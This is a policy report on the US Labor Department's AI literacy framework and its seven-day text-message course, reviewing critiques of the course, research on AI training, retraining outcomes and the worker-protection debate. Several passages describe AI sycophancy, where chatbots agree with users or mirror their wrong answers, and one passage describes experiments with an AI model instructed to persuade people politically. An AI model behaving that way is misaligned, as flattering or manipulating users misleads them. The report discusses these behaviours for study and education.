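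Arist says that 98% of Americans have a cell phone, that courses sent to phones get more than three times the adoption of traditional online learning, and that short daily lessons get eight times the completion rate. It cites no study for the last two figures. The completion claim can be true only if no more than 12.5% of people finish the courses used for comparison, since eight times any higher rate would exceed 100%. The claim is also about the format in general, so it doesn't show how many people finish this course.

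The Department promises on its website that any cell phone will work, "including basic flip phones". The lessons and quizzes do work on any phone, but all seven daily challenges use an online game or an AI tool, so someone with a flip phone and no internet would miss the hands-on part of the course. Staff at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, noticed this problem when they took the course. The firm's *Can the Department of Labor’s AI Readiness Course Make America AI Ready?* suggests encouraging people without home internet to do the interactive parts at a public library.

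### The seven lessons

Six researchers analyzed the course for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Their paper, *Make America AI Ready* (Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026), gives the text of the lessons, quizzes and challenges that participants received between 25 and 31 March. A MeriTalk reporter who also took the course quotes a few sentences missing from the Princeton copy, so that copy seems slightly condensed, but the two accounts agree on what each lesson covers.

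| Day | Main lesson | Challenge | Content area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI finds patterns and makes predictions, and can be confidently wrong | Play Google's Quick Draw, in which AI guesses what a person is drawing | Understand AI Principles |
| 2 | How AI learns, why it hallucinates, and who answers for its mistakes | Have a chatbot write a comic insult in the style of a movie trailer | Understand AI Principles |
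| 3 | Clear prompts get better results | Make a funny song with the music tool Udio | Direct AI Effectively |
| 4 | A good prompt has a goal, context and expectations | Photograph the fridge and ask for recipes, or a messy room and ask for advice | Direct AI Effectively |
| 5 | Five roles that AI can play, with a list of tools | Ask for three ways to handle a problem at work | Explore AI Uses |
| 6 | How to check and improve an output | Ask for restaurant recommendations, then correct and fact-check them | Evaluate AI Outputs |
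| 7 | Private information, human judgment and higher-stakes tasks | Ask for a plan to use AI in one part of work or life | Use AI Responsibly |

The Department of Labor's web page for the course, *AI Ready*, lists uses of AI on Day 3 and prompting on Days 4 and 5, in the same order as the framework. The lessons people received covered prompting before uses. This matters little to someone taking the course alone, but a trainer who planned classes around the web page would teach the wrong lesson on Days 3 and 5.

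The fifth lesson follows the framework most closely. Its five roles match the five examples in the framework's content area on uses, in the same order but with friendlier names.

| Example in the framework | Role in the course | What the course suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity tools | Productivity helper | Draft emails, summarize documents |
| Information support | Research assistant | Answer questions, create learning materials |
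| Creative assistance | Creative partner | Produce first drafts, design ideas and images |
| Task-specific applications | Task helper | Fix a leaky faucet, learn Excel formulas, translate |
| Decision-support systems | Decision support | Compare options while the person decides |

For the course, the Department moved some of the framework's examples out of the workplace. The framework illustrates task-specific applications with code, transcription and data entry, while the course uses a leaky faucet. The decision-support examples change more, from forecasts and risk assessments to a list of pros and cons. That is easier for a beginner to try but won't prepare anyone for a risk score that appears on a screen at work.

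The sixth lesson turns the framework's advice on evaluation into a checklist of accuracy, completeness, relevance and soundness. It also goes beyond the framework by covering AI-made images, video and audio that people receive from others. Participants learn to check where the material came from and to look for oddities such as strange hands or warped text. Image generators now make fewer of those mistakes, so checking the source will stay useful for longer than looking for oddities.

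In the Princeton copy, the last lesson leaves out two of the framework's five topics on responsible use. Participants aren't taught to check their employer's AI policy, and the lesson doesn't cover plagiarism, impersonation or how to report misuse. The first omission is odd in a course for workers, since the course could have added one text suggesting that they ask a manager which tools they may use.

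The lessons also make a technical mistake by merging training and inference, which the framework separates. On Day 2, participants read that when they like an AI's response, "it learns that approach worked". A company may use such ratings to train a later model, but they don't change the one in use. A participant could easily conclude that a chatbot will remember every correction, and then stop checking for mistakes it has made before.

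### What the Princeton researchers found

Castleman and colleagues consider the course a useful start. They praise its text format, short daily lessons, and frequent reminders to check AI's output. In one example, a person follows ChatGPT's advice to a Mexican restaurant and finds that a nail salon has replaced it. They also approve of a quiz question about a coworker who submits an AI-written report containing an invented statistic. The correct answer is that the coworker is responsible, not the tool or its maker.

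Castleman and colleagues' most serious criticism is that the course encourages people to share sensitive information before warning them about it. On Day 7 the Department tells people never to give AI tools their passwords, Social Security numbers, medical records or confidential work data, and a quiz question adds full income details. But on Day 3 it urges people to try giving AI a photo, a PDF or a recording of their voice. On Day 4 it recommends pasting in a résumé and sharing monthly expenses, and calls using one's own data a "power move". On Day 5 it suggests asking about medical symptoms before seeing a doctor, and on Day 6 it has people share their address to find a restaurant.

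Some of these contradictions are worse than others. A symptom is less revealing than a medical record, and the restaurant exercise in the published text requires only "your area", which could be a whole city. The course's work exercises, which Castleman and colleagues don't list, may be riskier. On Day 4 the Department suggests pasting in a confusing email to find out what the sender wants. On Day 5 it asks people to describe a problem at work to an AI tool and "add details". A home health aide could easily describe a patient. The warning about confidential work data doesn't come until Day 7, so anyone who drops out before then never gets it.

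The framework is partly responsible. It lists responsible use last, and it discusses supplying data to AI and protecting data in separate content areas. But it doesn't prescribe a teaching order, and the Department chose the exercises when it wrote the course. Castleman and colleagues recommend moving the privacy lesson earlier, explaining settings such as temporary chats, and replacing "never share" with a basic account of what could go wrong. They recognize that a complete ban isn't realistic, because AI is often more useful when it has personal information. The course already has a better rule on Day 7, "share the task, not the secrets". Applying that rule on Day 4 would have meant deleting the phone number from the résumé before pasting it in.

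Castleman and colleagues also found the quizzes too easy. When participants have to pick the reason AI confidently states false things, the options include "AI likes making things up to test you" and a slow internet connection. The published text has 18 questions with a single right answer, and the right answer is the longest option in all 18, though once by only one character. A participant could get full marks without reading a lesson by always choosing the longest answer.

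The researchers would prefer some questions without a simple answer. For example, they suggest asking what options a worker has if an employer requires everyone to use AI, which may also let the employer monitor workers' productivity.

Participants also get little help when they answer incorrectly. The researchers compared the replies to right and wrong answers and found them similar or identical. The researchers suggest that a future course could use an AI model to assess people's answers and adapt its replies. The Department could make a simpler fix now by writing a short reply to each of the 39 wrong options in the 18 questions, explaining the mistake. These faults are in the course rather than the framework, which recommends giving learners real-time feedback.

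### Did AI write the course?

Castleman and colleagues suspect that AI wrote at least part of the text. One of them ran selected passages through Pangram, a tool meant to detect AI writing. The result suggested that the passages were entirely AI-generated, but the researchers say they give it little weight. They also noticed that the early lessons explain AI in terms of patterns and predictions, while Day 3 switches abruptly to instructions and results. Generating each lesson separately could explain both the change of terms and the contradictory privacy advice.

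Several human writers working quickly could do the same. Stockton said the Department developed the content, but its staff could have used AI to do so. Arist lists "AI-powered course creation" among the services that make the program possible, but that describes what its platform offers and doesn't show who drafted these lessons.

Castleman and colleagues argue that the Department should have disclosed any use of AI in this work, which would have given participants a good example of AI's benefits and risks, and that a human reviewer should have caught the contradictions. They don't object to the use of AI itself. The quiz question about the coworker's report applies here too, because the Department is responsible for the course it published whether a person or AI wrote the first draft.

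### Companies and products in the lessons

The last lesson refers participants to an AI summit sponsored by Arist, with the motivational speakers Tony Robbins and Dean Graziosi. The summit appeared to be free, but Castleman and colleagues wondered what paid courses the speakers might promote there. They argue that people should know who benefits when they follow a federal agency's recommendation.

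The fifth lesson also lists 13 products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. One of them, the chart-making tool Datawrapper, doesn't use AI at all, according to its maker. Craig Holman, an ethics specialist at the nonprofit Public Citizen, told NPR that listing products in a government course amounts to using public resources for private interests. Stockton replied that the Department isn't endorsing any company and had named a range of tools for people to consider if they choose. A list is defensible because beginners need to know the names of some tools. The Department's apprenticeship web page has a one-sentence disclaimer for its list of company resources, and that sentence is short enough to include in a text message.

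The course links to a video called "101 ways to use AI," which suggests asking a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat. This could poison someone, and it conflicts with the course's own advice to verify anything that involves safety. Michigan Public reported that Stockton declined to answer questions about the mushroom advice and that the Department did not respond to NPR's follow-up requests. Arist did not respond to a request for an interview.

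None of these problems comes from the framework, which names no products. One careful person could find mistakes like these in an afternoon by opening every link.

### How well the course follows the delivery principles

The course does best on prerequisites, because a person needs very little equipment or experience to start. The Department was right to make that a priority. The daily challenges also meet the principle of hands-on learning for anyone with a smartphone. Castleman and colleagues think the games are good at helping people get over their fear of AI, but would like later exercises to show how AI could save time at work.

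Other kinds of practice don't fit in a text message. Participants can't ask the course a question when they are confused, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas found surprising in a course about AI. The firm's reviewers also thought dense lessons were hard to read as texts. They noticed that the course doesn't mention sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. The framework doesn't mention it either. A participant who asks a chatbot about a business idea may get encouragement even if the idea is bad, and wouldn't learn why from the course's checklist.

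The Department teaches everyone the same lessons, so it largely fails to follow the principle of fitting instruction to a person's work. The course includes examples for a landscaper and a nursing assistant, but has no version for either occupation. The final challenge partly makes up for this by asking people to describe their job to an AI tool and request a plan. This is a clever use of the technology, but a beginner has to judge the plan alone.

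On human skills, the course tells participants that AI provides 80% of a result and that their judgment and personality provide the other 20%. It gives no source for these proportions, which can't be right for every task. It often tells people to use their judgment but, as Challenger, Gray & Christmas object, does little to develop it. Reminding workers to look for faulty arguments won't teach those who can't already recognize them how to do so.

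The course ends with links to further resources, a modest version of the framework's pathways for continued learning, but offers no next lesson. It also has nothing for the managers and counselors the framework is meant to prepare. A job center could fill both gaps by assigning the texts before its first class and having a counselor discuss the answers. The seven ten-minute lessons take 70 minutes, so the center would still have plenty to teach in its eight hours of class.

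### How many people took it, and what they learned

Ten days after the course launched, California's workforce agency, the Employment Development Department, asked its network to "spread the word" in *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026). In May, OTAN's *New AI Course* (2026) recommended the course to adult-education teachers as a way to teach AI without a computer lab or reliable Wi-Fi. The US Department of Labor also advertises it to apprenticeship programs.

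As of early December 2026, neither the Department nor Arist appears to have published how many people enrolled, how many finished or what they learned. A week after the launch, the Department claimed positive results, and Stockton spoke of "tremendous positive feedback" in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL’s AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout* but gave no numbers. Arist would have at least some of these figures, since it advertises real-time analytics.

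Michael Ioffe, Arist's chief executive, said at a conference in late March that early data showed the course "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage". But the course opened to the public on 24 March and takes a week, so hardly anyone could have finished it by then. His data must have come from a pilot, from people partway through, or from the first few finishers.

The questions participants answer would make such a claim hard to check anyway. According to the course's web page, people start by choosing whether they are a total beginner, have tried AI a little or use it sometimes. At the end they report how often they use AI tools, with options from "daily or almost daily" to "not yet, but I'm more open to it now". The two scales don't match, so Arist can't measure a change by comparing them. People who drop out never see the closing question, and it has no option for someone who took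 the lessons and decided against using AI.

More use isn't the same as more literacy either. People who answer "occasionally" get a challenge to find one routine task for AI that week, and those who answer "a few times a week" get praise. But someone who used chatbots daily before the course and now uses them less, having learned to distrust their medical answers, might have learned the most. To detect this kind of learning, the Department could text everyone a short version of the job center's planted-error test on the first and last days and publish the results.

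Castleman and colleagues propose a second course, "AI 201", with better technical explanations and more about AI's effects on workers and society. The Department doesn't appear to have announced one, replied publicly to their analysis, or published a corrected version of the first course. In July, Sonderling said the Department was working with the National Science Foundation and the Department of Education on an AI curriculum for students, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department eyes AI curriculum akin to China’s teachings*.

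## Evidence on whether AI training helps workers

AI training could help workers use AI tools better (for example, by catching more of a chatbot's mistakes), produce more or better work, and find jobs more easily or earn more. Each benefit needs its own evidence, because training can produce one without the others. A clerk who learns to check every AI summary against its source will make fewer mistakes but may finish fewer summaries. If the clerk does finish more, the employer may assign more reports without raising the clerk's pay.

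Researchers have studied each benefit differently. Several experiments test whether a short lesson changes how people use AI. Most experiments on output test the effect of giving people an AI tool, not of training them. The best evidence on pay and employment comes from ordinary job training, most of which had little to do with AI.

### Using AI tools

Even a very short lesson can change how people respond to AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI model instructed to change their views. Some participants saw a brief warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Their beliefs moved 48.1% less than those of people who saw no warning (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The warning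 did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI in general.

But everything the model wrote in these experiments was meant to persuade, so a participant who resisted all of it would have looked like a success. Workers have a harder task, because most of what a chatbot writes is correct and they have to find the errors.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson with high school seniors. The students solved math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students followed the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. Students who had read it also ignored more of the correct recommendations.

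TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes a similar result from two German experiments. Participants sorted geometric shapes with AI advice that the researchers made worse over time. Urging participants to be skeptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it.

These results expose a weakness in the job center's planted-error test. Someone who distrusts everything could mark every sentence and find all eight errors, so the trainer should also count the correct statements that people mark as wrong.

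Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 76 middle school students attended a two-hour workshop on AI literacy and 40 did not. The workshop was close to a short version of the framework, covering how language models work, why they fail, and habits such as adding context to a prompt and asking follow-up questions. On the science tasks that followed, trained students asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others, according to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*. They were also better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct. If students were not randomly assigned to the workshop, some of this gap may reflect earlier differences between the groups. The workshop might also work differently for adults who have used chatbots for years.

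Training can also improve the advice people get from AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people completed survival ranking tasks, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who began with poor rankings got poorer advice, because the assistant tended to mirror what they had written. Participants then received either general training in prompting or training focused on sycophancy, and repeated the exercise. After training, the assistant copied fewer wrong rankings and gave better advice, but errors from the conversation still affected its answers. Because the study had no untrained group, these preliminary results can't separate the benefit of training from that of practice. They do suggest that lessons on prompting should cover sycophancy, which both the framework and the text-message course leave out.

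In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants scored about three points higher than a reference group who had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. The study is awkward for AI literacy courses because participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

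Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published study's two experiments with about 500 participants. The researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But they didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who seek out technical knowledge may be more confident to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that a course would make anyone overconfident. It still gives trainers a reason to go beyond the framework's first content area, on how AI works. They could have trainees guess their score on each exercise before seeing the answers.

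The overconfidence finding is another reason not to judge a course by self-ratings. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people did a role-playing exercise about how developers train a language model, then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group of 133. The gap is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a respectable gain for a single exercise if it reflects skill. It could also reflect confidence, since Verí found almost no correlation between self-ratings and test scores.

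### Producing more or better work

Many experiments have found that AI raises productivity, but most don't test training. In the trials that *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews, researchers encourage one randomly chosen group to use generative AI and give the other group no access to it. The difference between the groups is the effect of having the tool. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give both groups the tool and train only one.

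Two of the larger findings on AI at work don't measure the effect of training, because neither compares trained workers with untrained ones. In three trials with 4,867 software engineers, those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed 26% more code changes. A training company that quotes this figure is citing the effect of the software, not of training. In Denmark, users of AI chatbots in eleven occupations estimated that they saved about 2.8% of their working hours. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites both figures, which date from 2024 and concern much older tools than today's.

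Low usage in another study from the same paper hints that training could matter. More than 7,000 office workers had an AI assistant built into their software, but the average participant used it in only 41% of the weeks. Some may not have known what to do with it, but others may have had no use for it, which a course wouldn't change.

Anand and Idan (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They randomly assigned people, as stand-ins for early-career office workers, to study a technical subject with either traditional resources or an AI model. Participants' ability to get useful output from the model, filter it and verify it predicted who improved, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The framework's areas on directing AI and evaluating outputs are meant to teach similar skills.

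Anand and Idan recommend short training in these skills. Their result supports the choice of skills, but it doesn't show that a short course can teach them. People who were good at questioning a chatbot may have spent years learning to question other sources. The experiment also included a simpler aid, conceptual maps of the subject, which narrowed the differences between participants. An employer could try something similar, such as a one-page checklist for a common task, before paying for a course.

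People who do better work with AI may also not get better at doing that work without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then did a follow-up task without AI. People who used the assistant intensively did well on the first task however much effort they made. On the follow-up, they did substantially better only if they had also worked hard at the first task. The researchers randomized access to the assistant but not effort, so the harder workers may just have been more able. Even so, a course that assesses only what people produce with a chatbot would not detect this difference in how well they work without one.

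### Pay and employment

Selection bias can distort studies of job training, because people who choose training differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people take an AI course at a job center and 70 of them have jobs six months later, compared with 50 of 100 people who turned the course down. The difference of 20 may overstate the course's effect, because the people who signed up may have been more organized, more confident or better at finding child care. If 65 of them would have found jobs anyway, the course accounts for only five of the 20 additional jobs.

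Official figures often have no comparison group. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) notes that in 2023, 70% of participants in WIOA's core programs had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after they left, but that doesn't show how many would have had jobs without the programs. Reports of poor results have the same problem. *(404) Job Not Found* (Oduro and Akanegbu, 2026) reports that many workers who take AI courses and bootcamps to help them get hired find only short-term, low-wage work. That is a good reason to distrust advertisements for such courses, but these workers might have done worse without the training.

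Researchers can reduce selection bias by matching each trainee with a similar person who didn't train. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) does this with records from WIOA and the law it replaced, the Workforce Investment Act (WIA). The initial data included more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023, but many records lacked an occupation or other details, so the main analysis covers about 108,000. It matches each trainee with someone who received only job search assistance, left the program in the same year, came from the same broad group of occupations, and was similar in age, education, location and other respects.

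Trainees from jobs with high AI exposure earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with during the nine months after training. Exposure means how many of an occupation's tasks a machine or language model could do. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common high-exposure jobs, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Trainees from low-exposure jobs gained more. Trainees who prepared for a highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from high-exposure jobs.

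Hyman and colleagues call an occupation "AI-intensive" if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not anyone in it uses AI, so the 29% figure doesn't measure the value of AI lessons. An office clerk who trained as a bookkeeper in 2015 could count as moving into AI-intensive work without learning to use AI. The training included nursing programs and courses in data analysis, and nearly all of it took place before ChatGPT existed. The result is more relevant to the job center's bookkeeper, who has to decide whether to add AI skills to bookkeeping or train for something else. On average, people from exposed jobs gained more by moving away from exposed work, though those who stayed close to it gained too.

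Matching can't account for traits that no database records, such as motivation. Hyman and colleagues argue that caseworkers, who decide who may enter training, add an element of chance to selection. But caseworkers could equally favor people they expect to succeed, which would make the bias worse. Stronger evidence in the study's favor is that trainees and their matches had similar earnings before the program, even though the researchers didn't match them on earnings.

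In a revised version with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains for people from high-exposure jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and partly to more training in skills that complement AI.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, based on 23 million WIOA records for 2017 to 2023. The program rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Wages often rose, but perhaps only because participants were recovering from a recent loss of income. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. With so many records, Jacobs and Canedy must have included many people who received job search help rather than training. They also measured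 how routine an occupation's tasks are, which differs from whether AI could do them. A minority of trainees could therefore have changed occupation and gained a lot while most participants returned to their old field. Jacobs and Canedy found the highest success rate in employer-led programs, especially apprenticeships.

### What randomized trials found

Random assignment addresses selection bias because chance decides who is offered training. The largest relevant trial is Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018), an evaluation of WIA's adult and dislocated worker programs that the Department commissioned. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at more than 200 American Job Centers to three groups, according to Mathematica. One group could get only core services, such as the resource room. The second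 could also get "intensive" services from staff, such as assessments and one-on-one career advice. The third could get all of this plus WIA-funded training.

The offer of training produced no detectable gain in earnings over 30 months. This is weak evidence against training, because many people who weren't offered it found it elsewhere. Half of the group with access to WIA-funded training enrolled in some kind of training, but so did 41% of those who could get only core and intensive services. If training had raised each extra trainee's earnings by $1,470 a quarter, the group's average would have risen by only about $132, which the trial could easily have missed. In *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA*, a response from the National Skills Coalition, Wilson (2019) rightly stresses that the evaluation reached no conclusion about vocational training.

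The labor market may also explain part of the difference between the trial's results and those of Hyman and colleagues. Unemployment averaged about 8% in 2012, when most people joined the trial, while the gains in the matched study came mostly from years when employers were short of workers. If AI reduces hiring, the trial may be the better guide.

The trial did find a clear benefit from intensive services. In surveys, people who could get them reported earning about $7,100 (20%) more over 30 months than the core group. Government earnings records showed a smaller gain of about $3,300 (7%) over 36 months.

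*Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, a 2026 review by the AI company Anthropic, covers 56 randomized US studies of job training. It found that, on average, the offer of a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The news site Work Shift gives slightly lower averages of about two points and $800. Most of the people in these studies were young or had low incomes, and the programs lasted six months on average.

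A few programs did much better by working with employers in one growing industry, screening applicants carefully and placing people directly into jobs. Some raised earnings by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, but attempts to copy them have often failed. The reviewers, David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, concluded that existing programs would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic has an interest in this subject, but that conclusion is not good publicity for an AI company.

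### From months of training to a few hours

None of these programs resembles the job center's eight-hour course. If benefits rose in proportion to cost, a $300 course would raise earnings by about $23 a year, based on Anthropic's averages. Benefits aren't strictly proportional to cost, but a claim that eight hours with a chatbot would raise pay more than six months of vocational training needs justification.

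People lose income while they train, and in Mathematica's trial these lost earnings were the main reason WIA-funded training looked like a net cost. An eight-hour course takes very little of a job seeker's time, so even a small benefit might justify it.

The success of intensive services is also encouraging because the extra help was modest. People in that group received, on average, only 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance than the core group, along with more workshops, assessments and help with expenses. Small amounts of help can apparently make a difference when they address the immediate problem of finding a job. This favors AI lessons that help people apply and interview for particular jobs over general lessons on how AI works. It also suggests that the counselor who attends the job center's course may help participants as much as the chatbot exercises do.

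Employers also learn much less about an applicant from a short AI course certificate than from a welding certificate, and they would learn even less if every applicant had an AI certificate.

### How to test the framework

No evaluation of the framework itself appears to have been published by early December 2026. The framework is harder to test than a course because it leaves so much to the trainer. If a course based on it failed, the cause might be the framework, the exercises or the trainer.

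A useful trial could randomly divide volunteers at about 20 job centers into three groups. Everyone would get the usual services and free access to the same AI tool, to separate the effect of training from the effect of access. The first group would get nothing more. The second would take an ordinary eight-hour AI course that an experienced trainer had designed without the framework. The third would take an eight-hour course built on the framework's content areas and delivery principles. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether the training helps, and comparing it with the second would show whether the framework adds anything. Each trainer should teach both courses, because otherwise differences in the trainers' skill might explain the results.

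| Question | What to measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do people use AI better? | Errors found in an AI summary, correct statements wrongly marked, private details pasted into a chatbot, and each person's guess at their own score | Before the course, at the end, and six months later |
| Do they produce better work? | Time and quality on one task with AI and one without | At the end and six months later |
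| Do they earn more? | Employment and earnings from state wage records, plus a survey | Every quarter for two years |

The people grading the work should not know which group a participant was in. Like the job center's final task, the six-month test should use an unfamiliar tool. The survey is needed because wage records leave out self-employment and informal jobs. In Mathematica's trial, the choice of data source changed the estimated benefit of intensive services by more than half.

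The researchers would have to count all participants in the groups they were assigned to, including those who never came to class. Otherwise selection bias would return, because people who finish a course are likely to be more motivated.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm), about 400 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in test scores. For employment, if 60% of people would find work anyway, detecting a rise to 62% would take more than 9,000 people per group, or about 28,000 across three groups. The WIA trial was a little larger than that. However, a two-point rise is roughly what six-month programs achieve. An eight-hour course could easily help half as many people, and a trial of 28,000 would probably miss an effect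 that small.

It would make sense to test 1,200 people's skills first, and to pay for the larger trial only if the gains last six months. If people can't catch more errors or do better work by then, the course is unlikely to have raised their pay.

A trial could show that AI training helps participants find work even if it doesn't increase the total number of jobs. For example, a warehouse worker who takes the course might get a dispatcher's job that would otherwise have gone to an untrained neighbor. To detect this, researchers could offer the course to most job seekers in some towns and only a few in others, then check whether untrained people did worse in the towns where more job seekers had taken it.

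## The dispute over what the framework leaves out

The U.S. Department of Labor argues in the framework that AI literacy will make workers more productive, help them advance, and keep them competitive as employers' expectations change. According to the department's press release, Chavez-DeRemer, then labor secretary, wanted all American workers "to share in the prosperity that AI will create".

Employers' demand for AI skills supports part of this argument. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in fall 2025. The association's members recruit college graduates, so the share is probably lower for the jobs that many job-center clients want.

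The government also has a good reason to get involved. Companies may hesitate to pay for training when employees can leave before the investment pays off, according to a task force quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). AI literacy is especially easy to take to another job, because a clerk who learns to check AI summaries can do it anywhere. Among Colorado businesses that use AI, only about 15% had trained current staff in the previous six months, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

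A flexible baseline can also spread quickly. The Department did not need a vote in Congress to issue one, and New Jersey passed the five content areas on to its job centers within ten weeks.

Critics have raised four main objections, but most were criticizing AI labor policy in general rather than the framework, and some wrote before the framework existed. One way to tell whether an objection applies to the framework is to ask whether the Department could meet it by revising the eleven-page document. If only Congress, employers or unions could meet it, the objection is to broader policy.

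### AI that employers use on workers

Fisher Phillips pointed out soon after the release that the framework doesn't discuss worker protections or safeguards against discrimination. A course built on the framework could teach a dispatcher to draft a delivery schedule with AI, but it wouldn't teach a driver what to do when AI sets the schedule.

Employers already use AI in this way. Sara Steffens, who works on labor policy at the nonprofit We Build Progress, gave a House subcommittee several examples in *Testimony of Sara Steffens*. Burger King is testing a headset in 500 restaurants with a chatbot that listens to customer interactions and rates employees' friendliness. Nurses report that AI-generated scores underestimate how sick their patients are, which leaves the nurses without enough time or staff. Steffens also said that nearly three-quarters of US employers use tools to track workers,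 though that figure deserves some caution because it comes from ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software.

The Department once had advice on this subject. On 16 October 2024, under President Joe Biden, it published *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, which set out eight principles for employers and AI developers: worker empowerment, ethical development, human oversight, transparency, labor rights, using AI to help workers, supporting workers whose jobs AI changes, and responsible use of workers' data. K&L Gates' *The DOL Publishes Best Practices That Employers Can Follow* (2024) summarizes the practices listed under each principle.

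| | 2024 principles | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Employers and AI developers | Workers, employers, trainers, state and local agencies |
| AI in hiring, discipline and dismissal | Employers should not rely on AI alone | Not covered |
| Notice | Employers should tell workers in advance about AI systems | Not covered |
| Data | Employers should limit what they collect and let workers dispute errors | Workers should keep confidential data out of AI tools |
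| Unions | Employers should bargain in good faith over AI and monitoring | Not covered |
| Training | How to interpret an employer's AI systems and raise concerns | How to use AI tools, check outputs and report misuse |
| Sharing the gains | Employers should consider higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours | Workers may become more productive and advance |
| Legal force | None | None |

As the last row shows, what workers could have gained from the principles was limited, because the Department told employers in 2024 that they could commit to the principles without adopting any of the listed practices. The principles still had broad support. FedManager's *DOL Unveils AI Principles Designed to Protect Workers' Rights* quotes praise from the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, and from the Partnership on AI, a consortium that includes Google and Microsoft.

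The principles lasted three months. Trump revoked the Biden order behind them on 20 January 2025 and soon ordered a review of related policies. The Department withdrew the principles that month, according to *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025). It also took down a bulletin on how employers' use of AI can break wage and leave laws, according to *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Cooley, 2025). The Department has added a notice to the press release announcing the principles, warning that some releases may "not reflect current policies". It does not appear to have announced a replacement since, so employers should treat the principles as a record of an earlier administration's views.

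In the National Employment Law Project's *Trump's rollback of AI guardrails leaves US workers at real risk*, Josh Boxerman objected that the administration's approach "strips out consideration of civil rights, job quality and the impact on workers". He was criticizing the wider rollback, not the literacy framework.

The best reply is that the laws haven't changed. Cooley's lawyers say that federal bans on discrimination still apply when an employer uses AI to choose whom to hire, and that wage law still applies when software tracks people's hours. Illinois has also passed a law, effective in 2026, against uses of AI that result in discrimination. A training guide doesn't need to repeat employment law, and the Department's training agency couldn't enforce it.

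This reply works better for lawyers than for drivers. A person has to suspect that software made a decision before challenging it, and according to Steffens no federal law requires employers to tell staff that they are being monitored. SHRM's *DOL Releases AI Literacy Framework* reports that the White House is trying to dismantle state AI rules, so workers can't count on states to require disclosure either.

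The Department could meet much of this objection in its next revision by adding a topic on how to find out whether AI played a part in a decision about one's job, how to ask for a human review, and where to complain. A job center trainer could hand out an invented rejection email that arrived two minutes after the application and ask the class what they would do next. The lesson would take half an hour and would help people use their existing rights, though it would not create new ones.

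### Who has to adapt

Under the framework, workers experiment with AI, read job postings, look for training and take responsibility for the results. Employers have tasks too, but the Department doesn't suggest that they consult workers before introducing AI. Unions want the Department to recommend this.

The AFL-CIO represents nearly 15 million workers in 63 unions, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*. It published its agenda, *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025), on 15 October 2025, four months before the framework came out, so the agenda can't be a response to the framework. The federation wants employers to negotiate with workers over new technology. It also wants workers who lose their jobs to AI to get advance notice, income support and effective retraining.

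The AFL-CIO also wants workers to know what data an employer collects about them and to have it collected only if they opt in. Under its proposals, a human would review automated decisions, and workers could appeal decisions about schedules, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Workers could also use their professional judgment to override AI without being punished, especially where safety is at stake. Companies whose AI systems harm workers would face financial penalties.

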